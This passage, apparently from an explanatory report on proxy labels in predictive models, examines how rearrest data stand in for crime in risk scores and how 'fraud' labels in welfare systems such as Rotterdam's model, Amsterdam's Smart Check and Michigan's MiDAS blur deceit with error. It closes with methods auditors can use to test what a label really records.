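| Expected future crimes | 6 / 1.5 = 4 | 6 / 1.2 = 5 |
| Expected future arrests | 4 × 0.5 = 2 | 5 × 0.2 = 1 |

A model that uses only past arrests treats these two people alike. If it also uses the district, it correctly predicts that the first person will have more arrests, but then wrongly ranks that person as more dangerous.

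A model trained on the proxy will predict the true outcome at least as well without an added feature if, among people who are the same on all the other features, the added feature is positively correlated with the proxy but negatively correlated with the true outcome, or the reverse. Accuracy here means mean squared error, and this version of the result assumes that the prediction is linear in the added feature. If the proxy differs from the true outcome only by independent random noise, extra information generally helps.

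Zanger-Tishler and colleagues also used records of 25,918 felony arrests in a large American county between 2013 and 2019. Their smaller model used a person's age and number of past arrests, and their larger one added whether the latest arrest took place in a heavily policed district. The researchers had real data on rearrests but had to simulate offending. Which model better predicted the simulated offending depended on how much influence they assumed the district had on crime.

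A developer can calculate how the district correlates with rearrest, but not how it correlates with offending, because that depends on crimes nobody recorded. If living in a district has a strong effect on crime, leaving it out of the model would be a mistake. Information about policing can also be useful, since someone who knew the two arrest rates in the example could use them to work out the correct estimates of four and five crimes. The harm comes from giving the district to a model trained only to predict arrests.

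### People whom the court did not release

A judge must predict what would happen if a defendant were released. Rearrest data can't show this for detained defendants, who have little opportunity to commit a crime in the community. The labels are therefore selective, as they were for the coma patients, and this problem is separate from that of unsolved crimes.

Suppose a judge detains 60 of 100 defendants who look identical in the data and releases the other 40, of whom 10 are arrested again. The rearrest rate among those released is 25%. If the judge had released everyone, the rate could have been anywhere from 10%, if none of the 60 were arrested again, to 70%, if all of them were. The judge may have detained the 60 after hearing something alarming in court, in which case 25% is too low for the whole group. An analyst who enters 0 for every detained person gets 10% and trains the model to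 rate the defendants judges worry about most as the safest, much as the pneumonia model did with asthmatic patients. ProPublica partly avoided this error by not counting time in jail or prison towards the two-year follow-up period.

Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error*, try to correct for selective labels and proxy error at once. They allow the proxy's error rates to differ by decision. This makes sense for bail because released defendants who must take regular drug tests are more likely to be caught using drugs. Their method also gives more weight to people who were unlikely to receive the decision they got. If judges release only a tenth of defendants with certain features, each one released counts as ten. In experiments on medical and employment data with known outcomes, models that corrected for only one of the two problems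 were often unreliable.

The method would need strong assumptions if applied to bail. Defendants of every kind must have some chance of release, which may not be true of people accused of murder. The data must also include everything that influenced both the judge's decision and the outcome, so an alarming remark in court that nobody wrote down would invalidate the correction. And someone has to supply the proxy's error rates or find cases from which to estimate them.

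### Is rearrest good enough?

One defence of the label is that rearrest matters in itself. A sheriff planning the number of jail beds wants to know how many people police will bring in, so a prediction of arrests is right for that purpose. An arrest also takes up police and court time whether or not the person is guilty. But a judge who detains someone before trial usually does so to protect the public, and a crime harms its victim even if police never solve it. Arrests also depend partly on where a police department sends its officers, so a change in patrols could raise a person's score without any change in what that person is likely to do.

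A stronger defence is to predict only violent arrests, which one group of researchers called "the most unbiased criterion" available. The racial make-up of people arrested for violence roughly matches what victims report in national surveys, and studies of known crimes had not found higher arrest rates for Black offenders. Police also have less discretion to ignore a serious assault than cannabis possession. Violent-arrest rates were stable across prisoners released in 1994 and 2005, which suggests that changes in record-keeping affect this label less.

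Fogliato and colleagues' 2021 study weakens this defence. Two groups can have similar arrest rates on average even when the rates differ greatly between cities and offences, and a risk score applies to one person in one place. Rearrest for a violent offence is probably still a better label than "any arrest" for a court concerned with violence. Such arrests are also rarer, so a model has fewer cases to learn from. ProPublica found that only 20% of the people COMPAS predicted would commit a violent crime were arrested for one within two years. Using convictions would remove many arrests of innocent people, but it would miss even more offences and add the decisions of prosecutors and courts to those of the police.

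The choice of label also affects a legal argument about whether fairness rules make the public less safe. Critics of these rules point out that adjusting a model to equalise error rates between racial groups usually makes it less accurate, and they infer that courts would release more people who go on to commit crimes. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, reply that accuracy here means accuracy in predicting rearrest. If the rearrest data are biased, the adjusted model may predict crime better even though it predicts rearrest less well.

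This is a good reply to the critics' inference, but Cofone and Khern-am-nuai go further and conclude that fairness constraints on COMPAS do not reduce the kind of accuracy that matters. That is harder to support, since they acknowledge that no reliable data exist on who commits crimes. They also say they know of no evidence that Black people commit crimes at a significantly higher rate than others. The victim surveys are such evidence for violent crime, although they don't show why the rates differ and don't cover drug offences. If an adjusted model predicts rearrest slightly less well, a court cannot tell from that alone whether using it would lead to more crime or less.

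## Fraud: when irregularity stands for deceit

A benefit agency's "fraud" column often includes people who deceived nobody. Someone who misread a letter, or whose caseworker entered the wrong wage, can be labeled 1, the same as someone who forged payslips. The column also misses people whose fraud went undetected, just as a rearrest column misses people who committed crimes but weren't caught.

### Five things a 1 can record

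Legal definitions of fraud vary. Under the common law of English-speaking countries, someone suing for fraud generally has to prove that the defendant made a false statement about something important, knew it was false or did not care whether it was true, and meant the victim to rely on it. The victim must also have relied on the statement and lost something as a result. Criminal laws often do not require a loss but still require some form of dishonesty or intent. Ordinary carelessness is therefore not usually enough, even if some officials think it should be.

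The main American food-assistance scheme, the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), has a similar rule. According to APHSA, an association of American human-services agencies, federal regulations define fraud as deliberately misrepresenting or concealing information to get benefits improperly. An agency must establish this in an administrative or criminal process before it can punish anyone. The Congressional Research Service (2018) notes that enrolling twice can be fraud or an error, depending on the circumstances.

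A 1 in a "fraud" column may meet this standard or fall well short of it:

| What the 1 records | What somebody has established | What is missing for fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Proven intent | The claimant knowingly lied or hid something | Nothing, if the hearing reached the right result |
| A rule broken by mistake | The claimant gave wrong information, or none | Knowledge and intent |
| An overpayment | The office paid too much | A false statement or concealment, knowledge and intent |
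| The agency's own error | An official miscalculated or ignored a report | Any wrongdoing by the claimant |
| A caseworker's suspicion | The file looked odd to somebody | Everything |

Labels based on proven intent have the most trustworthy positives, but their negatives are poor because they include every deceiver whom the agency never investigated, could not convict, or let off with a repayment plan. A model trained on these labels may therefore learn which frauds are easy to prove. Broader labels capture more deceivers but also wrongly include many honest people.

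An agency can record the cause of an overpayment instead of reducing each case to one digit. North Carolina's manual for food-assistance staff, published by the state health department (NCDHHS), sorts overpayments into agency errors, inadvertent household errors and intentional violations. A column with those three values would let a later analyst count only intentional violations as fraud.

### Twenty-two causes of a payment error

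States record more detail when they check the accuracy of SNAP payments. Each month they review the benefits of a random sample of households and enter the findings on the US Department of Agriculture's *Quality Control Review Schedule*. For each mistake, the reviewer notes the part of the case it affected, what went wrong, the primary cause, the amount, when it happened, and how the reviewer discovered and verified it.

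The form lists 22 causes. Fifteen are agency errors, such as bad arithmetic, a programming fault or failing to act on something the household reported. Three others are wrong information from a third party, such as an employer; a faulty match with federal records; and a change that nobody had to report or act on. Only four concern what the household did. Two of these cover information that the household failed to report or reported wrongly, and the other two cover the same failings when the reviewer is referring the case for an investigation of intent.

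The case of the woman who reported her job after six weeks would probably get the code for unreported information. If the reviewer suspected that she had hidden the job, her case would get the code for withheld information. If she had reported it on time and the office had ignored her, her case would get a code for an error by the office.

The codes for suspected intent record that a case was referred for investigation, but not what the investigation found. To learn whether the suspicion was right, someone would have to link the form to the investigation. The form also allows only one primary cause per mistake, so it cannot fully describe a case in which someone reported late and the office then lost her letter.

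These reviews produce a national payment error rate, which was 10.62% in fiscal year 2025, according to USDA (2026), down from 10.93% a year earlier. USDA (2025) stated that the rate was "not a measure of program fraud". The rate adds underpayments to overpayments, so a state that wrongly gives a family too little raises its own error rate.

*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) explains that under a 2025 federal law, states with a payment error rate of 6% or more must start paying part of the cost of benefits in October 2027. Many states already use predictive models to choose which cases to double-check. In Chohlas-Wood's simulation, the model's label is 1 if a household's benefit was wrong by more than a set tolerance, which was $56 in fiscal 2024.

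This label is reasonable for payment errors, and officials can tell from its name what it records. It would be a very poor label for fraud, because it assigns a 1 to a family that a clerk underpaid by $60 and a 0 to a household that lied to gain $50.

Chohlas-Wood also simulates a language model that would check case documents for mistakes before the state pays anything. Chohlas-Wood assumes that the model could detect 14 of the 15 kinds of agency error but neither of the two kinds of household error that lead to a referral for suspected intent, because a hidden job would not appear in the documents. In the simulation, combining these checks with risk scores lowered the error rate below 6% in 26 of the 27 states and other jurisdictions that started at or above that level. Where risk scores alone could also get the rate below 6%, they typically took about seven times as much staff time. These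 results depend on assumed detection rates, since no state has yet tried the system. If the results hold in practice, a state could greatly reduce its error rate while catching hardly any more fraud.

### Rotterdam: deliberate and accidental breaches

Rotterdam used a much less informative label. From 2017 to 2021, the Dutch city ranked its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients with a machine-learning model built with the consultancy Accenture, and typically investigated the 1,000 to 1,500 people with the highest scores each year. Some investigations only involved documents, but in others investigators went to people's homes and reportedly searched through laundry and counted toothbrushes.

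Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, obtained the model and found that it used 315 inputs, including age, language skills, time at the current address and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. The model combined 500 decision trees. Each tree applied up to nine tests to a person's data and produced a number. Each new tree was trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones, and the model converted their combined output into a score between 0 and 1.

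The city trained the model on people it had already investigated, each labelled "yes fraud" or "no fraud". "Yes fraud" covered both deliberate and accidental breaches of the law, so a recipient who hid a second income received the same label as one who forgot to report a new flatmate.

About half the people in the training data had a "yes fraud" label, but when Rotterdam investigated a random sample, it found breaches in only about 21% of cases. Even careful readers can misread that figure. Lighthouse Reports describes it in one place as the share of people found in "some form of illegality" and in another as the share who "committed some kind of fraud".

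The city's own evaluation found the model only 50% better than random selection. If 21 breaches turn up among 100 randomly chosen recipients, about 32 would turn up among 100 chosen by the model. The label did not record intent, but if, for illustration, a quarter of those breaches were deliberate, investigators would find eight deceivers and disturb 92 other people.

How the city chose people to investigate created a separate problem. Some cases came from anonymous tips and others from themed investigations, which might cover all the young men on welfare in one neighbourhood. The training data also included people chosen at random and people chosen by the model. Because the city retrained the model every year, the model's past selections helped determine what it learned next.

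People under 27 made up about 7% of recipients but only 0.4% of the training data, or 52 people. Yet age was the model's most important input, and younger people got higher scores. More accurate labels from investigators would not have fixed this, because 52 people are too few to learn much from.

The results for language are harder to interpret. When the reporters changed everyone's record to show poor Dutch, the model flagged 2.22 times as many people as when they changed it to show good Dutch. The label might have captured people who had misunderstood official letters. But the city might also have investigated people with poor Dutch more often, or they might really have broken the rules more often. The reporters did not have the labels for individual people, so they could not separate these explanations.

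### Amsterdam: applications worth investigating

In 2019, Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model to screen new welfare applications, a job caseworkers normally did. The city wanted to avoid the discrimination found in earlier Dutch systems. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes how the city consulted experts and benefit recipients, left out gender, nationality and age, and reduced the inputs to 15. Officials could see how each input affected the model's score.

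The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. Its label was "investigation worthy", and the city admitted to Lighthouse Reports that its labeling process was open to subjective interpretation. Whether something is worth investigating depends partly on what the investigators are looking for, how much money is at stake and how busy they are. An honest applicant with confusing bank statements may be worth investigating, so the label can be correct even though the applicant did nothing wrong. A skilled forger's application may also be too tidy to look suspicious.

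People describing the system did not always keep this distinction. City documents described the aim as finding incorrect applications, while the Pulitzer Center account describes the training as a search for signs of potential fraud. More than half of the training cases were labeled "investigation worthy", yet a city welfare adviser said that more than half of investigations into applications found no evidence of wrongdoing. The two figures may cover different cases, but if they cover the same ones, some people were labeled "investigation worthy" even though investigators found nothing against them.

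Amsterdam tested its first model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports gives these results for the first model:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the model | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Flagged wrongly, as a share of everyone in the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
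| Flagged wrongly, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Flagged, among those not worth investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The city chose to equalise the measure in the second row, so that needless investigations would burden each group equally. The model was biased against non-Dutch applicants on that measure, but on the measure in the third row, a flag was more likely to be wrong for Dutch applicants.

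Every row except the first depends on who was "really" worth investigating. The figures imply that this label applied to 47% of the Dutch applicants and 60% of the non-Dutch ones. If investigators were quicker to find a non-Dutch applicant's papers suspicious, their judgments created part of that gap, and some of the model's flags that were counted as correct were mistakes. Checking this would require reliable labels for what the applicants had done.

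To correct the bias, the city reweighted the training data. It gave positive cases more weight if the applicant had a Western nationality and less weight otherwise, and did the reverse for negative cases. In tests, this made wrongful flags about equally common in the two groups. Reweighting did not change any labels, so a badly judged application kept its label and only its weight changed.

The city then tried the model on nearly 1,600 live applications in mid-2023. Smart Check flagged more people than caseworkers had, but the share of flagged people who deserved investigation hardly improved. The bias had also reversed. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants, and it was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men.

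Nobody has established why the bias reversed, and chance may have played a part. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women, those errors would affect 80 men and about 98 women. A gap at least that large would appear about one time in six even if the model treated both sexes alike. The reweighting, changes in who applied, and differences in investigators' judgments are other possible causes.

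The city ended the pilot in November 2023, after spending an estimated €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 on a consultancy. It went back to using caseworkers, although its own tests had found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. *Researchworthiness*, the city's public entry for Smart Check in the Dutch Algorithm Register, still listed the system as out of use after a September 2025 update.

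### Correcting for too many positives

Some of Amsterdam's trouble came from the mix of its training cases, not from the meaning of "investigation worthy". More than half of the cases were positive, but caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. A model trained on such data gives scores that are too high for ordinary applicants, and the city investigated anyone who scored above 0.56.

If the share of positives is the only difference between the training data and real applicants, the correction is simple. Let τ be the share of positives in training and π the share among real applicants. The odds of an outcome are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen. Then

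corrected odds = learned odds × [π / (1 − π)] / [τ / (1 − τ)]

For simplicity, take τ as 50%. A score of 0.56 means odds of 0.56 / 0.44, or 1.27, so applications like this one are 1.27 times as common among positives as among negatives. If real applicants include 7 positives for every 93 negatives, the corrected odds are 1.27 × 7/93, or about 0.096, a probability of about 9%.

| Score learned at 50% positives | If 21% are really positive | If 7% are | If 3% are |
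|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 21% | 7% | 3% |
| 0.56 | 25% | 9% | 4% |
| 0.80 | 52% | 23% | 11% |
| 0.95 | 83% | 59% | 37% |

With 7% positives, an applicant would need a score of about 0.93 to be more likely than not to deserve investigation. The 7% is only an illustration, because it is the rate at which caseworkers flagged people. The true share could be higher if they missed many cases, or lower if they flagged people needlessly. The 3% column comes from a council of benefit recipients and advocates, which told the city that only around 3% of applications were fraudulent, and fraud is a different category from deserving investigation. A random sample judged under a written definition would give the city a better estimate than either figure.

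The correction multiplies everyone's odds by the same amount, so it never changes how people rank. It matters in Amsterdam, which used a fixed threshold, but it would not have changed whom Rotterdam investigated, because Rotterdam took the people at the top of its list.

Correcting the model's scores to the true base rate also fails when the investigated people differ from everyone else in other ways. Lighthouse Reports gives the example of a city that finds women mostly through tips and men mostly through themed investigations. Suppose that 21% of each sex have broken a rule, but the tips are good enough that 60% of the investigated women have broken one, compared with 40% of the investigated men. If the city investigates equal numbers of women and men, half the training cases are positive, and the model learns scores of 0.60 for women and 0.40 for men. Correcting to a base rate of 21% changes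 these to about 0.29 and 0.15. The average is now about right, but the difference between the sexes is entirely due to how the city chose its cases.

In these two cities, then, the label explains only some of what went wrong:

| Problem | Likely source | What could fix it |
|---|---|---|
| Smart Check flagged too many applicants | Too many positives in training and a low threshold | Correcting the scores or raising the threshold |
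| Rotterdam's model had little evidence about young people | Sampling | Investigating more of them at random |
| Rotterdam's scores did not separate forgetting from hiding | Label | Recording intent separately |
| Amsterdam's investigators could disagree about one file | Label | A written definition, and several readers per file |
| Smart Check's bias reversed | Unknown | A longer trial with independent judgments |

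Lighthouse Reports concludes that a higher threshold could easily have fixed the over-flagging. Raising the threshold would have led to fewer investigations, but a flag would still have meant only that an application looked worth investigating.

### Michigan, student grants and family benefits

An agency can also create bad fraud labels without training a model. In 2013, Michigan introduced MiDAS, a computer system for administering unemployment benefits. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, the state built it to find discrepancies in claimants' records, decide automatically whether the claimants had committed fraud, and collect money from them by intercepting tax refunds and garnishing wages.

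MiDAS followed fixed rules. When it found a discrepancy, it sent the claimant a questionnaire that might ask whether they had intentionally given false information. According to Justia's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), certain multiple-choice answers led to a finding of fraud, and so did failing to return the questionnaire. The rules therefore treated a missing response as evidence of intent. But some claimants never received the questionnaire, and because MiDAS also reviewed the previous six years of claims, others had it sent to an online account they no longer used.

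An agency lawyer later testified that he had advised against these rules, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment*. The agency switched off automatic fraud findings in August 2015, after staff warned that the system was finding fraud too often. In November 2015, the federal labor department concluded that the practice had broken federal regulations.

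The state then reviewed 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed. In Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), it reported these results:

| How the agency reached the original finding | Findings | Reversed on review |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

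Together, these come to about 44,000 reversals, or 70%. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported a widely quoted figure of 93%, which comes from an earlier review of only some of the cases. In most of the reversed cases, the ledger correctly showed that the claimant had been overpaid, but the agency was wrong to treat the overpayment as fraud because the claimant had not intended to commit it.

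In other cases claimants had not even been overpaid. Employers reported wages by the quarter, and the agency later discovered that claimants had not earned them in the weeks they claimed benefits. Findings were more reliable when an investigator had looked at the file, but the agency still reversed nearly half of those. In January 2024 a court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*).

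Dutch students who live away from their parents get a larger grant, and the student-grant agency, DUO, looked for students who claimed it while living at home. According to Amnesty International's *Profiled Without Protection*, a 2011 amendment lowered the burden of proof by redefining living away from home. DUO no longer had to show that a student lived with their parents. If it was "plausible" that the student did not live at their registered address, DUO could assume that they lived with their parents and were abusing the grant. A student who had moved in with a friend and not updated the register could now be treated as abusing the grant.

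Dutch law does not define "fraud" or "abuse" for these grants. People usually use both words for intentional violations, but DUO tested where the student lived. Between 2012 and 2023, it used a formula to choose whom to check, giving more points to students who were young, lived near their parents or attended vocational courses. Officials based the formula on experience and "common sense", not on labels from past cases. Caseworkers then picked students for home visits from the resulting list.

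Outside researchers found that the system disproportionately selected students with a non-European migration background. In November 2024, the education minister announced that the government would reverse all decisions resulting from the system and compensate the students. If DUO had trained a model on its past decisions instead, the model would have learned both the broad definition and the agency's uneven choice of whom to visit.

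France's national family-benefits agency, CNAF, scores households to decide whose files to check for overpayments, which can happen without deceit. CNAF told Lighthouse Reports that it had never audited its model for bias. Campaigners have taken the agency to court, claiming that the score discriminates against disabled people and people on low incomes. Choosing households more fairly would not settle whether an overpayment is evidence of fraud.

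Another Dutch system, SyRI, mixed the categories openly. This national system linked data from many government bodies to produce "risk notifications". *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) quotes a government memorandum under which a notification could concern possible fraud, unlawful use of benefits or failure to comply with the law. The government's examples of warning signs included owning several garages and having owned several vehicles, which supposedly suggested hidden wealth. A court struck down the SyRI legislation in 2020 because it violated the right to privacy.

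More than a hundred Dutch municipalities used a scorecard that treated driving a taxi or living in a poor neighbourhood as a sign of fraud risk. Lighthouse Reports' *Junk Science Underpins Fraud Scores* found that nobody had externally validated its weights.

### Payment cards: quicker labels, different disputes

Banks that look for payment-card fraud have better labels than welfare agencies do. A cardholder who sees an unfamiliar purchase can dispute it, and the bank may then take the money back from the shop in what is called a chargeback. Banks receive many disputes, usually within weeks or months of the purchase, and the cardholder normally knows the most important fact, whether they made the purchase.

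The definition is also simpler, because a bank can know that a thief's purchase was unauthorised without investigating whether the cardholder was careless or dishonest.

Chargebacks still include several kinds of case. Some cardholders dispute a purchase because they forgot it or do not recognise the shop's billing name. Others dispute a purchase they know they made because they want the goods for free, in which case the cardholder is the deceiver. Some want a refund because a parcel never arrived. Banks record a reason for each dispute, so a model builder can exclude delivery complaints, but the recorded reason may just be what the customer said.

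The 0s can be wrong as well. A recent purchase may have a 0 only because the cardholder has not checked the statement yet, and some people never notice a small theft. If the bank declines a purchase, it may never learn whether the purchase was genuine, so the labels are selective here too.

The definition of fraud becomes contested with confidence tricks. Suppose a criminal persuades someone to buy gift cards and read out the codes. The victim authorised the purchase, so it should be labelled 0 in a column for unauthorised purchases, but it should be labelled 1 in a column for purchases that resulted from deceit. Getting the labels sooner would not help the bank decide which column it needs.

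### Does finding errors early help claimants?

Welfare agencies have a serious defence of broad labels. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that recipients have to report changes in their income or living situation, and that the city wanted to find these changes quickly, before people received too much or too little for too long. Someone overpaid by €200 a month owes €400 after two months and €2,400 after a year, so an honest person who forgot to fill in a form may be grateful to be contacted early.

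For this purpose, a label that includes accidental breaches is the right one. A model trained to predict only deceit would miss the forgetful people whom early contact could help most. But this defence justifies a column called "unreported change", not one called "fraud", and it holds only if the people flagged are then helped. A letter or telephone call would be enough to correct many honest mistakes, and a home search is a poor way to do it. In Rotterdam, small errors sometimes led to large repayment demands or the end of a person's benefits.

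Michigan also searched through six years of old claims, far too late to keep debts small. Amsterdam had a better argument that screening would prevent debt, because it checked applications before payments began. The city projected that Smart Check would spare up to 125 people a year from debt collection and save €2.4 million. The pilot gave little support to this projection, since it mostly produced more investigations with about the same success rate as before. Investigations can also delay money that applicants urgently need, including those who are entitled to all of it.

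An agency that wants to help should look for underpayments as hard as it looks for overpayments. Rotterdam mentioned people who receive too little, but it trained its model to find breaches by claimants. Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who advised Amsterdam, asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. The American payment-error label is better here because it counts underpayments to people already in the programme, though it does not count people who never applied.

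SNAP's checks before payment are the closest match to the agencies' defence, since they can correct a mistake before anybody owes anything. They could also slow down approvals or lead to burdensome requests for documents. Chohlas-Wood does not measure these effects in the simulation and recommends that states track them alongside error rates. A city could test the defence more directly by randomly choosing half of the people its model flags, sending them a friendly request to check their details, and investigating the rest as usual. After a year, it could compare the two groups' debts, missed payments and confirmed cases of deceit.

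## What an audit can show about a label's definition

A city can run that experiment because it controls its own system. Journalists, courts and outside researchers are limited in what they can learn about a label because they depend on what an agency gives them. Here, "audit" means a systematic check of a system by outsiders or by the agency itself.

### Five levels of access

| What the auditors have | What they can learn about the label | What remains unknown |
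|---|---|---|
| The model's outputs | Which groups get high scores | Whether the label, the features or the choice of training cases is responsible |
| The model and its code | Which column the model predicts, and how each input changes the score | How well the scores match the labels |
| The label values | How often the model and the labels agree, for each group | What a 1 means |
| The written labelling rule | Whether the rule suits its purpose | Whether annotators followed it |
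| The original case files | Whether the labels follow the rule, and what a different rule would have produced | Facts that nobody recorded |

In the case of the claimant who reported her job after six weeks, auditors would learn from the outputs that the model gives her a score of 0.30, and from the code that the column is called "fraud". They would see from the labels that she is marked 1, and from the rule that 1 means a delay of more than 30 days. Only her file might contain her explanation for the delay.

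Auditors do not always get these materials through an orderly process. Lighthouse Reports asked dozens of cities for their fraud models, and only Rotterdam handed over both a model and its code, after nearly two years of requests. The city refused to release the training data and sent charts of each input instead, but the web page containing the charts accidentally included the real records, without names or labels.

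The reporters could change one characteristic at a time and see how the scores changed. Changing age alone raised the average score from 0.45 to 0.559. But without the labels, they couldn't tell whether the model made more mistakes about women than about men, or whether young people had more "yes fraud" labels. The code included a script for checking whether the model selected too many people from certain groups. Nobody could tell from the code whether the city had ever run the script, but the city confirmed that it hadn't.

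But the reporters did know that the labelling rule counted accidental breaches as "yes fraud", along with deliberate ones. A reader can learn more about what a high score means from that fact than from all 500 of the model's decision trees.

In Amsterdam, privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so the city ran tests that the reporters designed and gave them only the total numbers of right and wrong flags, broken down by characteristics such as gender and citizenship. These totals covered three datasets and the model before and after reweighting. Lighthouse Reports suggests this arrangement could become a template for audits that respect privacy.

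The arrangement required the reporters to trust the city, which could have altered the numbers, though they saw no sign that it had. A bigger problem was that the city could not fully reproduce its own work. It could not recreate the original division between training and test cases, and its new figures for the reweighted model differed from its published bias report by more than rounding could explain. The overall findings were the same. But without the original division, nobody can confirm that the city kept the test cases out of training, and mixing them would have made the model look better than it was.

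Even perfect replication would only have confirmed the counts. The reporters could not open a file to see why an investigator had considered it "investigation worthy".

### Comparing the rule with its purpose

The easiest test of a label requires only documents. In *Burying the Lead*, Kernahan, Bartels and colleagues (2025) applied this test to ten papers about tools that use patients' written records to support medical decisions. For each paper, they identified the clinical goal and what the tool was supposed to do to achieve it. They then described the ideal label, including who or what should produce it, and compared it with the label the developers had used.

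They found a mismatch in three of the ten:

- One tool was supposed to sort referrals to ear, nose and throat specialists by a hospital's official priority criteria. Its labels came from past referrals, which staff had not always sorted by those criteria.
- Another was supposed to help detect depression in cancer patients, which doctors often miss. Its label was a recorded diagnosis, so the missed cases had a label of "no depression".
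- The third was supposed to choose the best treatment for lower back pain. Its label was the treatment to which each patient had been referred, and the data did not show whether that treatment had worked.

All three development teams discussed the problem in their papers, but their summaries obscured it. One abstract described the model as "suggesting optimal treatments", so someone who read only the abstract would not have known that the model predicted referrals.

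This test can reveal that a rule would fail to serve its purpose even if everyone applied it perfectly, but it cannot show how many labels are wrong. Passing it is weak evidence that a label is valid, because developers may leave problems out of their papers. Kernahan and colleagues do not claim that the other seven labels are valid. When a paper did not say exactly what its label should record, they had to infer this from the tool's function, and another reader might have inferred something else.

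### Relabelling the files

If auditors have the case files, they can check the labels against a stated definition:

1. Write down the definition, such as "knowingly hid a change of circumstances".
2. Draw one random sample of files labelled 1 and another of files labelled 0.
3. Remove the old label, the model's score and any record of a penalty.
4. Have at least two people label each file independently, with "cannot tell" as an option.
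5. Compare the new labels with the old ones, and the readers with each other.

Suppose a column has 3,000 ones and 7,000 zeros, and the readers relabel 200 of each. They find deceit in 50 of the files labelled 1 and in 4 of those labelled 0. Scaled up to the whole column, that is about 750 deceivers among the ones and 140 among the zeros. Under this definition, three quarters of the ones are wrong, and about 84% of the deceivers are labelled 1.

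The second figure is much less certain because the readers found only four deceivers among the 200 zeros. The full 7,000 could plausibly include from about 40 to 350, so the column might catch as few as 68% of deceivers or as many as 95%. Auditors who care about missed cases need to relabel many more zeros.

A large gap between old and new labels shows that the old labels depart from the stated definition. If the readers often disagree with each other, the definition may be unclear, and if they often answer "cannot tell", the files probably lack the necessary facts. Relabelling cannot supply missing facts, such as why a claimant reported late if nobody asked her.

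Hiding the first verdict completely is also hard. A caseworker who suspected fraud may have written "failed to disclose" throughout the file, and readers who see this can guess the verdict. Auditors can remove such phrases, but they may also remove real evidence.

Amsterdam did something similar when its experts re-investigated the applications its first model had flagged. This could expose mistaken flags but not applications that both the model and the caseworkers had missed. The experts were also judging whether an application was "investigation worthy", so even perfect agreement would not have settled what that phrase meant.

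Auditors can learn more by having readers apply two definitions to each file. In the earlier example of 100 benefit files, this would show that 43 labels depend on which official's definition the agency uses.

### Comparing the label with other measures

Auditors without access to the files can compare the label with measures that come from a different source. Kraus and Kern (2024), in *Measurement Modeling of Predictors and Outcomes in Algorithmic Fairness*, use a method from psychology called structural equation modelling, which estimates a hidden quantity from what several measures have in common. In its simplest form, each measure follows the equation

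*x* = τ + λξ + δ

where ξ is the hidden quantity, such as a patient's health, τ is the measure's starting level, λ is how strongly it responds to ξ, and δ is error. If λ is lower for one group, the measure is a poorer guide to that group's health. For example, medical spending may track illness closely among people who can easily see a doctor and only loosely among people who cannot.

The analyst has to decide whether τ and λ should be the same for everyone. Using the same values preserves any average difference between groups, including one that exists only because the measures make a group look sicker than it is. Fitting separate values for each group removes the difference, even if one group really is sicker.

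In Kraus and Kern's simulations, shared values led to smaller prediction errors for each group and better-calibrated scores. But they wrote the rules that generated the data, so they knew which group differences were real. With real data, they advise against choosing a version only by how well it fits. An auditor therefore also needs information about the groups from outside the measures.

A label that disagrees with several independent measures of the same construct is probably a bad one. Agreement is less informative, since all the measures may share a flaw, as the 30-day and overpayment columns did.

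### Random samples and assumed errors

These tests reveal little about cases that nobody investigated. An agency can fill that gap by investigating a random sample of everyone the model will score and recording each finding in detail.

A random sample only corrects bias in who gets investigated, though. If Rotterdam's investigators counted accidental and deliberate breaches together in their sample, as the city's label did, the 21% they found was a rate of both kinds of breach rather than of fraud.

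When a random sample is too expensive, auditors can still ask how wrong the labels would have to be to overturn a finding. Let *r* be the share of a group with a 1, *u* the share of those ones that are correct, and *v* the share of zeros that should be ones. The true rate is then

*ru* + (1 − *r*)*v*

Suppose 20% of group A and 30% of group B have a 1 under "fraud", and the auditors want to know which group has more deceivers. They choose a plausible range for *u* and *v* and allow each group to fall anywhere within it:

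| Assumed errors | Deceit in group A | Deceit in group B |
|---|---|---|
| 25–50% of ones correct; 0–5% of zeros wrong | 5–14% | 7.5–18.5% |
| 40–50% of ones correct; 0–1% of zeros wrong | 8–10.8% | 12–15.7% |

Under the first set of assumptions, the ranges overlap, so the auditors cannot tell which group has more deceivers. Under the second, group B has more deceivers at any error rates within the assumed range. The sensitivity analysis of hidden recidivists used similar reasoning. Such a finding is only as reliable as the assumed range of error rates, which should come from evidence such as relabelled files. It also applies to only one definition at a time, because *u* and *v* are undefined until someone specifies what counts as a correct label of 1.

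### Medical costs or medical need

Auditors can also retrain a model to see whether the choice of label affects who gets selected. They change only the label, keep the same cases, features and training method, and use each model to select the same number of people.

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known study of this kind. It examined a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to find patients for "high-risk care management" programmes, which offer extra help from nurses and doctors. The stated aim was to find people with complex health needs, but the algorithm's label was the total cost of a patient's care in the following year.

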